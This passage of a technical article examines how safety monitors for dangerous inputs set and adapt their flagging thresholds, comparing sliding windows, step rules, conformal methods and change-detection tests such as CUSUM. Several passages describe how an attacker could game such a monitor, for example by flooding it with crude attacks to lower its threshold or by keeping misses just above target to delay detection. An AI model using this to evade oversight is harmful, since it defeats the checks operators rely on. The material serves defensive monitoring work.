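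The researchers mark recovery times on their plots but don't give the numbers. They count a method as recovered when the average miss rate over the ten runs, plus one standard deviation, falls below 5%. This test is stricter than the one in the table, where sampling error would leave roughly half of all monitors still above the target at the stated time. By a rough calculation for the simulated stream with audited labels, recovery under the stricter test comes after about 15,000 rounds for the 5,000-example window and 36,000 for the 10,000-example window. An operator who wants to be fairly sure that a particular monitor has recovered should plan for these longer times.

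Yamada and colleagues tested windows of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000 examples on a monitor that also retrains its scoring function. The normal inputs again came from CIFAR-10. At round 50,000, the unfamiliar inputs changed from photographs of scenes (Places365) to small photographs of objects (CIFAR-100), which look more like the normal inputs. The monitor started with a standard scoring function and then trained a small neural network on the features of an existing image classifier. It retrained this network after every 100 new relevant examples at first and after every 500 later. It used the examples in the window both to retrain the network and to set the threshold.

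Across five runs, smaller windows again adapted faster and had smaller violations, but their pass rate was lower. This system's wider margin is about 1.8, 1.3 and 1.0 points for the three windows. Separate tests switched the inputs from a mixture of very unfamiliar images to a mixture of more familiar-looking ones, and vice versa. The miss rate exceeded the target only when the new images were harder to tell from normal ones.

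Right after the shift, the retrained monitor missed more of the new dangerous inputs than a monitor with a fixed scoring function, because retraining specialises the function in the dangerous inputs seen so far. It lowers their scores relative to those of normal inputs, and the threshold drops too, so that more normal inputs can pass. Dangerous inputs of a new kind lack the features that the function has learned to penalise, so many of them score above the lowered threshold.

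To see how large this effect can be, suppose that retraining in the running example lowers the mean score of the old dangerous inputs from −6 to −10 and leaves all other scores unchanged. The correct threshold falls from 0.58 to −3.42, and the pass rate rises from 89% to 99%. If dangerous inputs with a mean of −5 then replace the old ones, the monitor misses 35% of them, compared with 8.2% under the original scoring function.

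Yamada and colleagues' retrained monitor recovered quickly because its scoring function also learned from the new examples entering its window, and so came to recognise the new inputs. Its pass rate was higher than that of the monitor with the fixed function, both before and after the shift. Whether retraining is worthwhile depends on how much harm the first misses after the shift can do. The plots understate these misses because they average over 50,000 rounds.

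### Choosing the length

The operator can narrow down the window's length in three steps.

1. Find the smallest usable window for the chosen target and margin. In the running example with complete labelling, this is about 330 relevant examples, but a window that short would pass almost nothing. A window of 500 passes 60% of normal inputs after the jump, and one of 1,000 passes 72%.
2. Decide on the longest tolerable recovery and convert it into relevant examples. If the operator can't limit the size of the shift, b may be as large as the target, so the recovery takes up to w(1 − ψ/α) examples. With 10,000 inputs a day, one in five of them relevant, two days bring 4,000 relevant examples. The longest window that recovers in that time contains about 5,400.
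3. Estimate how often the inputs change. If changes come faster than the window fills, it always holds a mixture of old and new examples, and the operator should shorten it. If they are rare, a length near the upper limit gives the best pass rate.

Sometimes no window length satisfies both of the first two steps. In the stream with ten relevant inputs a day, the smallest usable window takes 33 days to fill, so no window can meet a two-day recovery limit for a shift of arbitrary size. The operator has to either accept a longer recovery or use a fixed threshold strict enough for the shifts that seem likely.

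Between the two limits, the choice depends on how bad a miss is compared with a needless review. Suppose a jump like the one in the running example happens every 50,000 rounds. By the table's figures, moving from a 5,000-example to a 10,000-example window saves about ten needless reviews per 1,000 inputs, or 500 between jumps, and adds about 33 misses per jump. The longer window is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 16 times as bad as a needless review. If jumps come every 500,000 rounds, that figure rises to about 160.

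The same trade-off gives a general formula. Consider a period with T relevant inputs and N changes. After each change, the miss rate is off target by some average amount d for about w inputs, at a total cost of dNw. The rest of the time, the margin keeps the miss rate below the target by κ/√w, where κ is a constant, at a total cost of about κT/√w. Lengthening the window raises the first cost and lowers the second. Their sum is smallest when

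w = (κT / (2dN))^(2/3)

The best window length therefore grows as (T/N)^(2/3), where T/N is the average number of relevant inputs between changes. If changes become eight times as frequent, the window should be a quarter as long.

For the running example, T is 20,000, N is 1, κ is about 0.97 and d is about 0.014, which gives a window of about 7,800 examples. This calculation treats a miss rate one point above the target as no worse than one a point below it. If the operator considers the higher miss rate ten times worse, the best window shrinks to about 1,700 examples. The formula is crude because it ignores the part of the jump that the margin absorbs, but it gives a reasonable starting point.

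With the best window length, total regret is proportional to N^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Liang and colleagues prove that a method that restarts after detecting a change reduces this to √((N + 1)T), up to logarithmic factors, and that no method that sets its threshold from past scores can improve on this rate. If there is one change and the monitoring period becomes 100 times longer, the regret of the best fixed window rises about 22-fold, while the best possible regret rises tenfold. The fixed window does worse because it must be short enough to handle the change, which requires a wide margin even when nothing is changing.

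With gradual drift, a fixed window has no such disadvantage. Let V be the total drift, the sum of the distances between consecutive score distributions, where distance is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution functions. Old examples add at most about wV to the total error, and balancing this against T/√w gives a total error proportional to V^(1/3) × T^(2/3). Liang and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same rate, so no method can do much better than a well-chosen fixed window.

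Whoever supplies the inputs can influence a short window more easily than a long one, so the operator should also set a minimum threshold that stays fixed regardless of recent examples.

### Letting the data choose the window

The formula requires the operator to know how often the inputs change. *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference under Unknown Temporal Drift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) avoids this requirement by using the data to choose a new window each time. They wrote the method for prediction sets, but it estimates the (1 − α) quantile of recent scores, which is the monitor's threshold before any safety margin.

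The method needs a limit on sampling error for each possible window length k:

s(k) = 1.25 × √(2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / k) + 4 log(2/δ) / k

It then compares the candidate windows as follows.

1. Compute the threshold from the latest k examples.
2. For every shorter window of length i, measure what share of its examples score above that threshold. If nothing has changed, the share should be close to α.
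3. Subtract the difference that sampling error could explain, which is 1.2 s(k) + 0.8 s(i) with δ halved. Anything left over is evidence that the older examples in the long window no longer resemble the recent ones.
4. Take the largest remainder over all the shorter windows and multiply it by 5/12. This is the estimated bias of window k, and it is zero if no remainder is positive.
5. Choose the k with the smallest sum of estimated bias and s(k).

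With high probability, the resulting error is provably within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the smallest sum of bias and sampling error at any window length. After an abrupt change, the threshold is therefore about as accurate as one computed from exactly the examples since the change. If the distribution drifts by at most Δ per example, the best window length scales as Δ^(−2/3), and the method does about as well as that length without being given Δ. Spreading the running example's jump evenly over 10,000 relevant inputs gives a Δ of about 0.00001. Balancing the drift against one standard error of noise then gives a window of about 490 examples.

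The constants and logarithms hidden in this guarantee can determine whether a monitor adapts to a change. With the formulas above and δ = 10%, the value used in the researchers' experiments, the method would not detect the running example's jump. Calculated with expected values, the difference in step 2 never exceeds the amount subtracted in step 3, so the estimated bias stays at zero and the method keeps choosing the longest window. The monitor would then recover no faster than with the cumulative estimate. A jump from −6 to −2 is large enough to detect. After about 450 new relevant examples, a window containing only those examples scores better in step 5 than one reaching back to the start.

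Han and colleagues reduced the constants for their experiments because the theoretical ones were too large. They aimed for an error rate of 10% and compared their method with fixed windows on simulated data and on 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai between 2008 and 2023. The table shows the average distance between the actual error rate and the target, in percentage points, over 100 runs. Window lengths are in periods, which were weeks in the housing data and batches of one to nine examples in the simulations. In all three rows, they fitted the underlying prediction model to the latest period only.

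| Data | Chosen by the data | 1 period | 16 periods | 64 periods | 256 periods | 1,024 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, no change | 0.5 | 15.3 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Simulated, changing mean | 3.3 | 15.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| Apartment prices | 3.4 | 6.3 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.5 |

In each row, some fixed window matched or slightly beat the data-driven choice, but it was a different window each time. The 1,024-period window was best when nothing changed and among the worst when the mean kept moving. An operator who knows the stream well can therefore choose a fixed window, while the data-driven method is more useful to one who would otherwise have to guess.

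The method would need some changes for use in a safety monitor. It can land on either side of its target, so the operator still has to add a margin to keep the miss rate below 5%. The proof also assumes independent examples, which an audited stream doesn't provide.

The method can also require a lot of computation. Liang and colleagues note that after t examples, the full method needs t quantile estimates and about t² evaluations of how many scores lie below a threshold. At the end of the running example, a single update takes about 400 million evaluations. Their method, which checks for drift and restarts, needs at most one quantile estimate and t such evaluations. Han and colleagues reduce the work by considering only windows whose length is a power of two, which weakens their guarantee by no more than a constant factor. With 20,000 examples, this leaves 15 windows and about 120 comparisons.

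*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) uses a related rule that does not explicitly estimate bias. It compares each candidate window with all shorter ones and chooses the longest for which no comparison shows a significant shift. The rule therefore prefers the more stable estimate unless it is significantly worse. For a monitor, this has the same weakness as the method above, because a shift too small to reach significance can still be large enough to make the monitor miss its target.

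Choosing the window from the data can also help the operator check a threshold already in use. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) uses an adaptive window to estimate a given model's current error. If the operator applied the same method to relevant examples and counted each miss as an error, it would estimate the current threshold's miss rate, and the operator would not have to decide in advance how far back to look.

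## Forgetting old data gradually

A sliding window gives each example full weight until it reaches a certain age, then drops it. The operator can instead reduce each example's weight gradually as it ages. In the simplest method, the monitor stores no examples, only its current threshold, which it adjusts slightly after each label.

### Moving the threshold after each label

After each relevant input, the monitor changes its threshold by this rule:

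λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(Zₜ − α)

As before, Zₜ is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. The operator chooses the step size, η. A miss raises the threshold by η(1 − α) and a catch lowers it by ηα. With a 5% target (α = 0.05) and a step size of 0.05, a miss raises the threshold by 0.0475 and a catch lowers it by 0.0025. If the monitor misses five relevant inputs in a hundred, the five rises and 95 falls cancel out. If it misses more, the threshold drifts upwards.

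Adding up all the moves shows what a shift costs. The number of misses beyond the target always equals the total rise in the threshold divided by η. After the running example's jump, the threshold has to rise by 1, so a monitor with a step of 0.05 makes about 20 extra misses on the way. (The figures for the running example in this section use expected values and complete labelling, unless stated otherwise.)

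With an audit rate of 20%, the audit weight makes each audited miss raise the threshold by 0.24, and the noise in the threshold more than doubles.

### The window that matches a step

The step size η determines how quickly the threshold forgets old data. Let f be the density of the relevant scores at the correct threshold, which is 0.0258 in the running example. If the threshold is too high by a small distance d, the miss rate is about fd below the target, and each relevant input moves the threshold back by ηfd on average. Any error therefore shrinks by a fraction ηf per relevant input, and the influence of an old label fades at the same rate.

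Each label also adds noise with variance η²α(1 − α). The noise and the pull back towards the correct threshold balance when the threshold's variance is ηα(1 − α)/(2f). Multiplying by f² gives the variance of the miss rate:

ηfα(1 − α)/2

With a window of w fully labelled examples, this variance is α(1 − α)/w. The two are equal when

w = 2/(ηf)

Gui and colleagues prove that, for steps that shrink slowly, the threshold fluctuates on the scale of √η, which agrees with this calculation.

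The table applies the formula to the running example. The wander is the standard deviation of the true miss rate when nothing is changing.

| Step η | Matching window | Wander | Rounds after the jump until the miss rate is 5.5% | Extra misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3,880 | 0.35 points | 14,700 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 1,550 | 0.55 points | 5,900 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 1.1 points | 1,500 | 5 |

The table stops at 5.5% because the rule has no safety margin, so its average miss rate approaches 5% without falling below it. An operator who wants a margin can set the rule's target below the real one, for example at 3.6%.

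The right step depends on the score's units. If a developer rescales the scores from 0–1 to 0–100, the step must be 100 times as large to have the same effect. The density f is also unknown in practice and may change with the inputs, so the operator can only estimate the matching window.

Under gradual drift, the threshold has to keep rising, and it rises only when the miss rate is above the target. If the correct threshold rises by v per relevant input, the miss rate settles v/η above the target, where η is the step size. For example, if the mean moves from −6 to −5 over 10,000 relevant inputs and the step size is 0.05, the miss rate is 5.2% for most of that time.

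### Fast up, slow down

With a 5% target, one upward move is 19 times as large as one downward move, so a threshold that is far too lax can recover much faster than one that is far too strict. In the earlier extreme case, the mean score of dangerous inputs jumps from −6 to 10 and the correct threshold rises by 16. With a step of 0.05, the threshold rises by the first 15 units in about 1,140 relevant inputs. If the mean then returns to −6, moving back down 15 units takes about 6,600.

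This asymmetry is slight for small shifts. The threshold rises by an average of 0.0016 per relevant input just after the running example's jump, and falls by an average of 0.0011 just after a jump back from −5 to −6.

The asymmetry suits a safety monitor, but it doesn't stop someone from lowering the threshold on purpose. An attacker can lower it by a full unit by submitting 400 crude attacks, all of which the monitor catches. In the running example, that undoes the whole correction made after the jump. A fixed minimum for the threshold limits the damage here too.

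### Weighting examples by age

An operator who stores the scores can directly reduce the influence of old ones by giving each example the weight ρᵏ, where k is the number of newer relevant examples and ρ is slightly below 1. The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores. The weights sum to 1/(1 − ρ), a common measure of the method's memory, but a sliding window with the same noise is about twice as long, 2/(1 − ρ). Close to the correct threshold, the step rule behaves like exponential weights with 1 − ρ = ηf.

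With ρ = 0.9996, the estimate is as noisy as one from a 5,000-example window. If the operator also keeps that window's safety margin of 1.4 points, the monitor recovers from the running example's jump after about 5,400 rounds instead of 8,700, with 5 extra misses instead of 9. It does better because the newest examples have twice the weight they would have in the window. The disadvantage is that the old examples still have 14% of the exponential weight after 5,000 new examples, when the window would contain no old data.

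Storing scores helps after a large jump, because the step rule uses only whether the monitor missed an input, not by how much. When the mean jumps to 10, the miss rate falls to 50% after about 250 relevant inputs under the step rule with a step of 0.05, but after only 80 under the weighted quantile with matching exponential weights. Over the whole recovery, the step rule makes about 320 extra misses and the weighted quantile about 150.

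*Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (Chrétien, Hoseini-Behbahani and Metzler, 2026) compared equal weights, exponential weights and the step rule on prediction intervals with a target coverage of 90%, or 10% misses. It combined these with two kinds of linear model, one that weighted all past data equally and one that gradually reduced the weight of older data, with a memory of about 111 observations. The table shows the average coverage on simulated streams of 2,000 observations.

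| Model | Threshold | No change | Two abrupt changes | Gradual drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Equal weights | 89.7% | 84.4% | 83.6% |
| Equal weights | Exponential weights | 89.6% | 89.1% | 88.6% |
| Forgetting | Exponential weights | 89.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| Forgetting | Step rule | 89.4% | 87.6% | 89.2% |

When the data didn't change, forgetting had little effect on the intervals, whose widths were all within 2% of one another. After the abrupt changes, exponential weights nearly restored the coverage even with the slow model, but the intervals were 72% wider than those of a benchmark method that needs much more computation. With the forgetting model, the intervals were about as narrow as the benchmark's. In a monitor, the slow model corresponds to a scoring function that no longer separates dangerous inputs from normal ones. Moving the threshold can restore the miss rate,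 but reviewers then have to do needless reviews until someone retrains the function.

The step rule was the weakest of the forgetting methods after abrupt changes. It also did badly on a short real stream, 731 days of bicycle rentals, where its coverage was 77%, compared with 86% for exponential weights. It took only about 0.01 milliseconds per observation, several times less than the methods that store past errors, but that saving hardly matters for a monitor whose labels come from human reviewers.

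### Adjusting the error level instead of the threshold

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, keep the stored scores and apply the step rule to the error level. At each relevant input t, the monitor sets its threshold at the 1 − αₜ quantile of the stored scores. The working level αₜ starts at the target α and then changes by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − Zₜ)

A miss lowers the level, which raises the threshold. Gibbs and Candès chose a step γ of 0.005 because it adapted to shifts while keeping the level fairly stable. With a 5% target, a miss lowers the level by 0.475 percentage points and a catch raises it by 0.025.

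Because the level is a proportion, the units of the score no longer matter. As long as the stored scores resemble the current ones, the matching window is 2/γ, or 400 examples for a step γ of 0.005. The miss rate then fluctuates by about 1.1 percentage points.

The method has a guarantee that holds for any sequence of inputs:

1. If the level falls below zero, the monitor flags everything. It then misses nothing, so the level can only rise. The level therefore never falls below −γ.
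2. After T relevant inputs, the level equals its starting value plus γ times the difference between the allowed misses, αT, and the actual ones.
3. The actual misses therefore exceed the allowed ones by at most (α + γ)/γ.

With a target of 5% and a step of 0.005, the monitor can exceed its allowance by at most 0.055/0.005 = 11 misses, however long it runs and whatever inputs it receives. It may also fall as many as 191 misses below its allowance.

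The guarantee becomes stronger if the operator caps the level at 5%. The same argument then applies from any starting point, so any stretch of k relevant inputs contains at most 0.05k + 11 misses. Without the cap, a long quiet period can raise the level well above 5%, and the monitor may then miss many more relevant inputs in a short time. The cap also makes the monitor stricter on average, so with unchanging inputs it would miss about 4% of relevant inputs instead of 5%.

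The guarantee covers observed misses, and like any long-run average it doesn't establish how likely the monitor is to miss the next input. Fang describes this as what the monitor gives up to adapt to unknown shifts. The guarantee also doesn't account for reviewers' workload. Suppose the monitor has stored 10,000 old examples when the mean jumps to 10. It misses nearly all of the first dozen dangerous inputs, and its level drops below zero. The correct level is now very low, because the new scores are a tiny share of those stored. After 200 new relevant inputs, the correct level is still only 0.1%, while a single miss lowers the monitor's level by 0.475 points. During that time, the monitor flags every input, including normal ones, roughly half the time. The guarantee is therefore unusable for an operator whose reviewers can't take on that much work.

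Audits weaken the limit further. If reviewers check one in five of the inputs that pass, the limit rises to about 15 and applies to the estimated number of misses rather than the true number. After 10,000 relevant inputs, the true number typically differs from the estimate by about 40.

The direct rule has a similar limit only if the scores have a known maximum. For a classifier that outputs a probability of safety, with the threshold starting at 0.9 and a step of 0.01, the limit is also about 11 misses. The Gaussian scores in the running example have no maximum, so the rule has no such limit there.

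Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target of 10% misses. When they kept the level fixed, coverage over two-year periods strayed far from 90% for several stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive level, coverage varied no more than the average of independent coin tosses would.

*Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested an adaptive method on 4,227 daily time series with a 90% coverage target, adjusting either the level or the threshold directly. With one forecasting model, coverage over the worst 20-step stretch missed the target by an average of 31 percentage points when the method adjusted the level and 24 when it adjusted the threshold. Adjusting the level restricts the method to thresholds within the range of past scores or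 to including every possible value, which is a handicap when errors grow larger than any seen before.

### Steps that shrink

With a fixed step, the threshold never settles. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, prove that even with unchanging inputs and scores in a bounded range, a fixed step produces thresholds that cover everything and thresholds that cover nothing, each infinitely often. A long enough run of misses is certain to happen, and it pushes the threshold past the highest possible score. With a small step, the wait for such a run can be longer than an operator's lifetime, but the threshold still fluctuates constantly in the meantime.

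They fix this by shrinking the step as labels accumulate. If the steps have an infinite sum but their squares have a finite one, the threshold converges to the correct quantile when the inputs don't change. Steps proportional to t^(−0.6) meet both conditions. For scores between 0 and B and any sequence of inputs, the observed miss frequency after T inputs is within (B + η₁)/(T × η_T) of the target. With these steps, that bound still goes to zero as T grows.

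The researchers compared shrinking steps of t^(−0.6) with a fixed step of 0.05 on 45,000 images in random order and on a series of electricity demand that shifts over time. On both datasets, coverage at each moment stayed close to 90% with the shrinking steps and oscillated with the fixed step. Long-run average coverage looked the same for both methods. Averages over 1,000 steps favoured the fixed step, because it makes the threshold overly cautious after a chance run of misses, which evens out the count. An operator who judges a monitor only by its recent miss count may therefore prefer the less stable one.

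Like the cumulative estimate, shrinking steps make a monitor respond more slowly the longer it has been running. The table shows how many new relevant inputs each monitor needs after the jump in the running example before its miss rate falls to 5.5%. The shrinking step is 10/t^0.6, and none of the monitors has a safety margin.

| Relevant inputs before the jump | Fixed step of 0.05 | Shrinking step | Cumulative estimate |
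|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,180 | 1,550 | 35,400 |
| 100,000 | 1,180 | 6,000 | 354,000 |
| 1 million | 1,180 | 23,600 | 3.5 million |

The wander before the jump falls down the rows, from 0.49 to 0.12 points with the shrinking step and from 0.22 to 0.02 with the cumulative estimate. The shrinking step therefore gives up some precision to slow down less. For unchanging inputs, Gui and colleagues measure this loss as regret, which grows like T^0.7 with these steps, compared with √T for ordinary conformal prediction. Liang and colleagues note that the convergence results don't readily extend to drifting inputs.

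Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow the operator to raise the step again after a suspected shift. The long-run frequency still converges to the target if resets are rare enough and the step doesn't shrink too quickly between them. Within those conditions, the operator chooses when to reset. In the running example, a reset to 0.05 after a million relevant inputs would shorten the recovery from 23,600 inputs back to 1,180.

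### Running several memories at once

The operator can run several step sizes at once instead of choosing one, and favour whichever has worked best lately. Gibbs and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, do this with eight copies of their earlier method and call the procedure dynamically tuned adaptive conformal inference. The step sizes double from 0.001 to 0.128, so by the 2/γ rule the copies' memories range from about 2,000 examples down to 16.

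After each label, the procedure works out which level would have only just caught the input and penalizes each copy for its level's distance from that one. With a 5% target, the penalty per unit of distance is 19 times as high for a level that missed the input as for one that was too strict. Each copy's weight shrinks exponentially with its penalty. The procedure then redistributes 0.1% of the total weight equally among the copies, so that one that has done badly for years can regain weight quickly. The working level is the weighted average of the eight copies' levels.

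Gibbs and Candès simulated a stream whose mean alternated between two values, with small jumps in the first and last thirds and jumps 20 times as large in the middle. Their procedure raised its average step soon after the large jumps began and lowered it when they ended. An older procedure, AgACI, which scores each copy on its whole record, was slow to raise its step and never lowered it. When nothing changed, AgACI was slightly more accurate, because the newer procedure's step can't settle at zero.

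A monitor with a 5% target would need a different list of steps. When a copy's level is 5%, a single miss pushes the level below zero if the copy's step is above 0.053, so the two fastest copies would flag everything after almost every miss. The experiments also showed that the average error can end up slightly off target, although the difference was too small to matter in practice.

Bhatnagar and colleagues go further and limit how long each copy runs. Their method, strongly adaptive online conformal prediction, starts a new copy at every input. In the simplest version, a copy started at input t runs for as many inputs as the largest power of two that divides t. For example, the copy started at input 12 runs for four inputs, and the one started at input 16 runs for sixteen. After 20,000 inputs, at most about 14 copies are active at once. Their ages vary widely, and some of them have used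 no data from before a recent change.

The theory limits the regret on every stretch of inputs, which is how much the method's total charge exceeds that of the best fixed threshold for the stretch. For a stretch of k inputs out of T, the regret is at most 15D√(k(log T + 1)), where D is the range of the scores. Because the constant is large, with 20,000 relevant inputs this limit is higher than the worst possible charge for any stretch shorter than about 2,700 inputs. It therefore guarantees nothing about the first few thousand inputs after a jump.

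In 2023, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested sudden shifts by running an image classifier on a stream that switched between clean and heavily corrupted photographs every 500 images. They measured coverage over stretches of 100 images, with a target of 90%. Their method and a simpler one, which runs a single copy whose step shrinks as past errors add up, stayed closest to the target, particularly at the switches. An earlier version of the Gibbs and Candès procedure adapted more slowly. On the larger of two image collections, Bhatnagar and colleagues' method needed smaller prediction sets than the simpler one for similar coverage.

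They also measured coverage over the worst 20-step stretch in each of 414 hourly time series. With one of the forecasting models, it missed the target by an average of 25 points with equal weights, 20 with exponential weights, 15 with the single copy and 14 with the full method. Part of each figure is due to chance. The simple step rule accounted for most of the improvement over exponential weights, and the many short-lived copies added only one point.

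### Revising old scores

All the methods so far keep the score each example received when it arrived. If the model has changed since, the stored scores come from a model no longer in use. *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift* (Jun and Ohn, 2026) introduces RetroAdj, a method that recomputes the scores after every new observation. It refits a regression model to the latest 250 observations, then calculates how far off the model would have been on each one if it had been fitted without that observation.

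Refitting the model 250 times at each step would be very slow. For kernel ridge regression, a method that predicts a value from similar past cases, there is a shortcut. The error without observation i is

(error of the full model on i) / (1 − Sᵢᵢ)

where Sᵢᵢ is the weight of observation i in its own prediction. With this formula and an efficient way to update the model, the work per step grows with the square of the window's length instead of its fourth power.

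Jun and Ohn simulated streams of 1,000 observations in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed after observation 250. The table gives average coverage (target 90%) and interval width over 50 runs of their linear example. Both versions used kernel ridge regression.

| How the error level adapts | Old errors kept | Old errors revised |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed step | 95.5%, width 4.13 | 90.5%, width 2.89 |
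| Dynamically tuned | 95.2%, width 4.16 | 90.4%, width 2.92 |
| Strongly adaptive | 94.5%, width 3.87 | 91.3%, width 3.04 |
| Single copy with a shrinking step | 94.6%, width 3.76 | 90.2%, width 2.72 |

Revising the old errors made the intervals 21 to 30% narrower, while which of the four ways of adapting the level was used made much less difference. The versions that kept the old errors covered too much on average, because the large errors from just after the change stayed in the stored set and kept the intervals wide. Over stretches of 250 steps, coverage with RetroAdj stayed close to 90% after the change, while coverage with the other methods did not readily return to that level. The pattern was similar for crime rates, electricity prices and the share price of the insurer AIG around the 2008 crisis. In these datasets, the other methods' coverage dropped sharply when the data changed and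 recovered gradually.

The equivalent in a monitor is to rescore the stored examples whenever the scoring function changes. If the function is fixed, as in the running example, rescoring changes neither the scores nor the threshold. If it is regularly retrained, rescoring could remove much of the mismatch between old scores and the new function. But the new function has usually been trained on those same examples, so it gives them lower scores than it would give to new dangerous inputs of the same kind, and the threshold would then be too low. Jun and Ohn avoid this by leaving out each observation in turn, which takes little computation only for models with a suitable formula. For a neural network, the operator would have to keep some labelled examples out of the training data and rescore only those.

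## Detecting the change and starting again

A sliding window forgets old examples whether or not anything has changed, so its operator pays for a wide safety margin every day to be ready for a shift that may come once a year. The alternative is to keep every example while the inputs stay the same and to discard the old ones only when a statistical test detects a change. If the test is quick and seldom wrong, the monitor has the narrow margin of the cumulative estimate in quiet periods and still recovers quickly after a shift. (The figures for the running example again use expected values.)

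### The cumulative sum test

The statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954 for industrial inspection. It compares two rates, the normal one and a higher one that the operator wants to detect. For a monitor, these can be miss rates at a fixed threshold. In the running example, the miss rate at a threshold of 0.58 is 5% before the jump and 8.2% after it.

1. Start a running total at zero.
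2. After each relevant example, add the logarithm of how much more likely the result is at 8.2% than at 5%. A miss adds log(8.2/5), or 0.49. A catch adds log(91.8/95), or −0.034.
3. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise an alarm when the total exceeds an alarm level, b.

Before the jump, 19 catches subtract more from the total than one miss adds, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the jump, it rises by about 0.009 per relevant example. Without the reset in step 3, a long quiet period would push the total far below zero, and the climb back would delay the alarm. The betting test described earlier has this problem.

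*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) describes a simpler version, which subtracts from each result the normal rate plus half the smallest rise worth detecting. With the same two rates, a miss adds 0.934 and a catch subtracts 0.066, nearly the same ratio as before.

Machine-learning researchers call an equivalent procedure the Page-Hinkley test, and they usually replace the fixed normal rate with the average of all results so far. That is a poor choice for a safety monitor, because a slow rise in misses also raises the average. The operator already has a target and can use it as the normal rate.

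### False alarms, delay and extra misses

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected time to the first alarm when nothing has changed. Kuhn, Mandjes and Taimre (2019), in *Practical Aspects of False Alarm Control for Change Point Detection*, give the limit on how quickly any test can react. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is about

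log(average run length) / (average rise in the total per example after the change)

and CUSUM achieves it. The denominator is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily one can tell the two distributions apart.

An alarm level of log(100,000), or 11.5, limits false alarms to at most one per 100,000 relevant examples on average. The table shows the effect of using this level when the miss rate rises from 5%. Each row uses a test tuned to that row's new miss rate, and extra misses are those beyond the 5% target. The last three columns assume that reviewers audit one in five passed inputs. Most misses then go unaudited, so more dangerous inputs arrive than reviewers label.

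| Miss rate after the change | Relevant examples to detect it, every miss seen | Extra misses, every miss seen | Labelled relevant examples to detect it, with audits | Dangerous inputs arriving in that time | Extra misses, with audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 11,600 | 120 | 53,000 | 56,000 | 560 |
| 8.2% | 1,300 | 41 | 5,800 | 6,200 | 200 |
| 15% | 160 | 16 | 680 | 770 | 77 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 22 | 42 | 23 |

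Small violations cause more extra misses in total than large ones before the test detects them. Halving the excess over the target makes detection take about four times as long, so the number of extra misses roughly doubles. An attacker who keeps the miss rate at 6% can get more past the monitor than one who tries everything at once.

The delay depends much less on the permitted number of false alarms. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds about 260 relevant examples to the delay of 1,300 in the second row.

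The formula is conservative, because an alarm level of 11.5 produces far fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 examples. Lowering the level in simulations until the average run length is exactly 100,000 can cut the 1,300 examples to roughly 650 and the 5,800 to roughly 2,100.

With an average run length of 100,000, a false alarm can still come well before the 100,000th example. Kuhn and colleagues note that the waiting time is approximately exponential, so the chance of a false alarm within the running example's 20,000 relevant inputs is about 18%. They suggest choosing the level to limit the chance of any false alarm over a stated period. A 5% limit over those 20,000 inputs requires an average run length of about 390,000, which adds only about 150 examples to the 1,300.

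The operator also has to decide which rise to tune for. A test tuned to 8.2% still detects a rise to 60%, though it takes about 40 examples instead of ten. But if the test is tuned to 60%, the total falls on average when the miss rate is 8.2%, so only an unusual run of misses would raise an alarm. Tuning for a small rise is therefore safer, as is running two tests side by side and allowing each half the false alarms.

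A real monitor has a safety margin, so its normal miss rate is below the target. In the running example, the cumulative monitor's miss rate is 4.0% after 10,000 relevant examples and 6.7% after the jump. To detect the jump, a test that compares the new rate with the usual 4.0% needs about 1,500 examples, while a test that compares it with the 5% target needs about 4,100. The faster test also reacts to changes that leave the miss rate within the target.

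The scores contain more information than the counts of misses. A CUSUM on the scores of relevant examples, tuned to a rise in their mean from −6 to −5, detects the change after about 370 examples when reviewers see everything and 450 when they audit one passed input in five. Auditing adds little delay because most of the evidence is in the flagged inputs, all of which reviewers label. But the method works only if the scores of flagged inputs shift along with those of missed ones. If a new jailbreak produces high scores while older attacks continue as before, the scores of flagged inputs stay almost the same. An operator can use the scores for an early warning but still needs to count misses.

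### Comparing the two parts of a window

CUSUM requires the operator to specify both rates in advance, but ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, requires neither. It keeps a window of past results that grows until its older and newer parts differ significantly.

1. Add the result to the window, which now holds n results.
2. Split the window at every possible point into an older part with n₀ results and a newer part with n₁, and compare their averages.
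3. For each split, calculate the largest difference that chance could plausibly explain:

   ε = √(2vℓ/m) + 2ℓ/(3m)

Here v is the variance of the results in the window, m is 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁), and ℓ is log(2n/δ), where δ is the permitted chance of a false cut at each step.
4. If the difference is larger than ε for any split, drop the oldest results until no split has a difference larger than ε.

*When to Retrain After Drift* (Fujiwara, Matsubara and Sakurai, 2026) attributes ADWIN's popularity to its proven limits on both false alarms and missed changes. These limits make ADWIN slower than a well-tuned CUSUM, because it checks every split and isn't given the two rates. With 10,000 old results at a threshold of 0.58 and a δ of one in 100,000, ADWIN needs about 5,000 new relevant examples to detect the running example's jump, compared with 1,300 for CUSUM.

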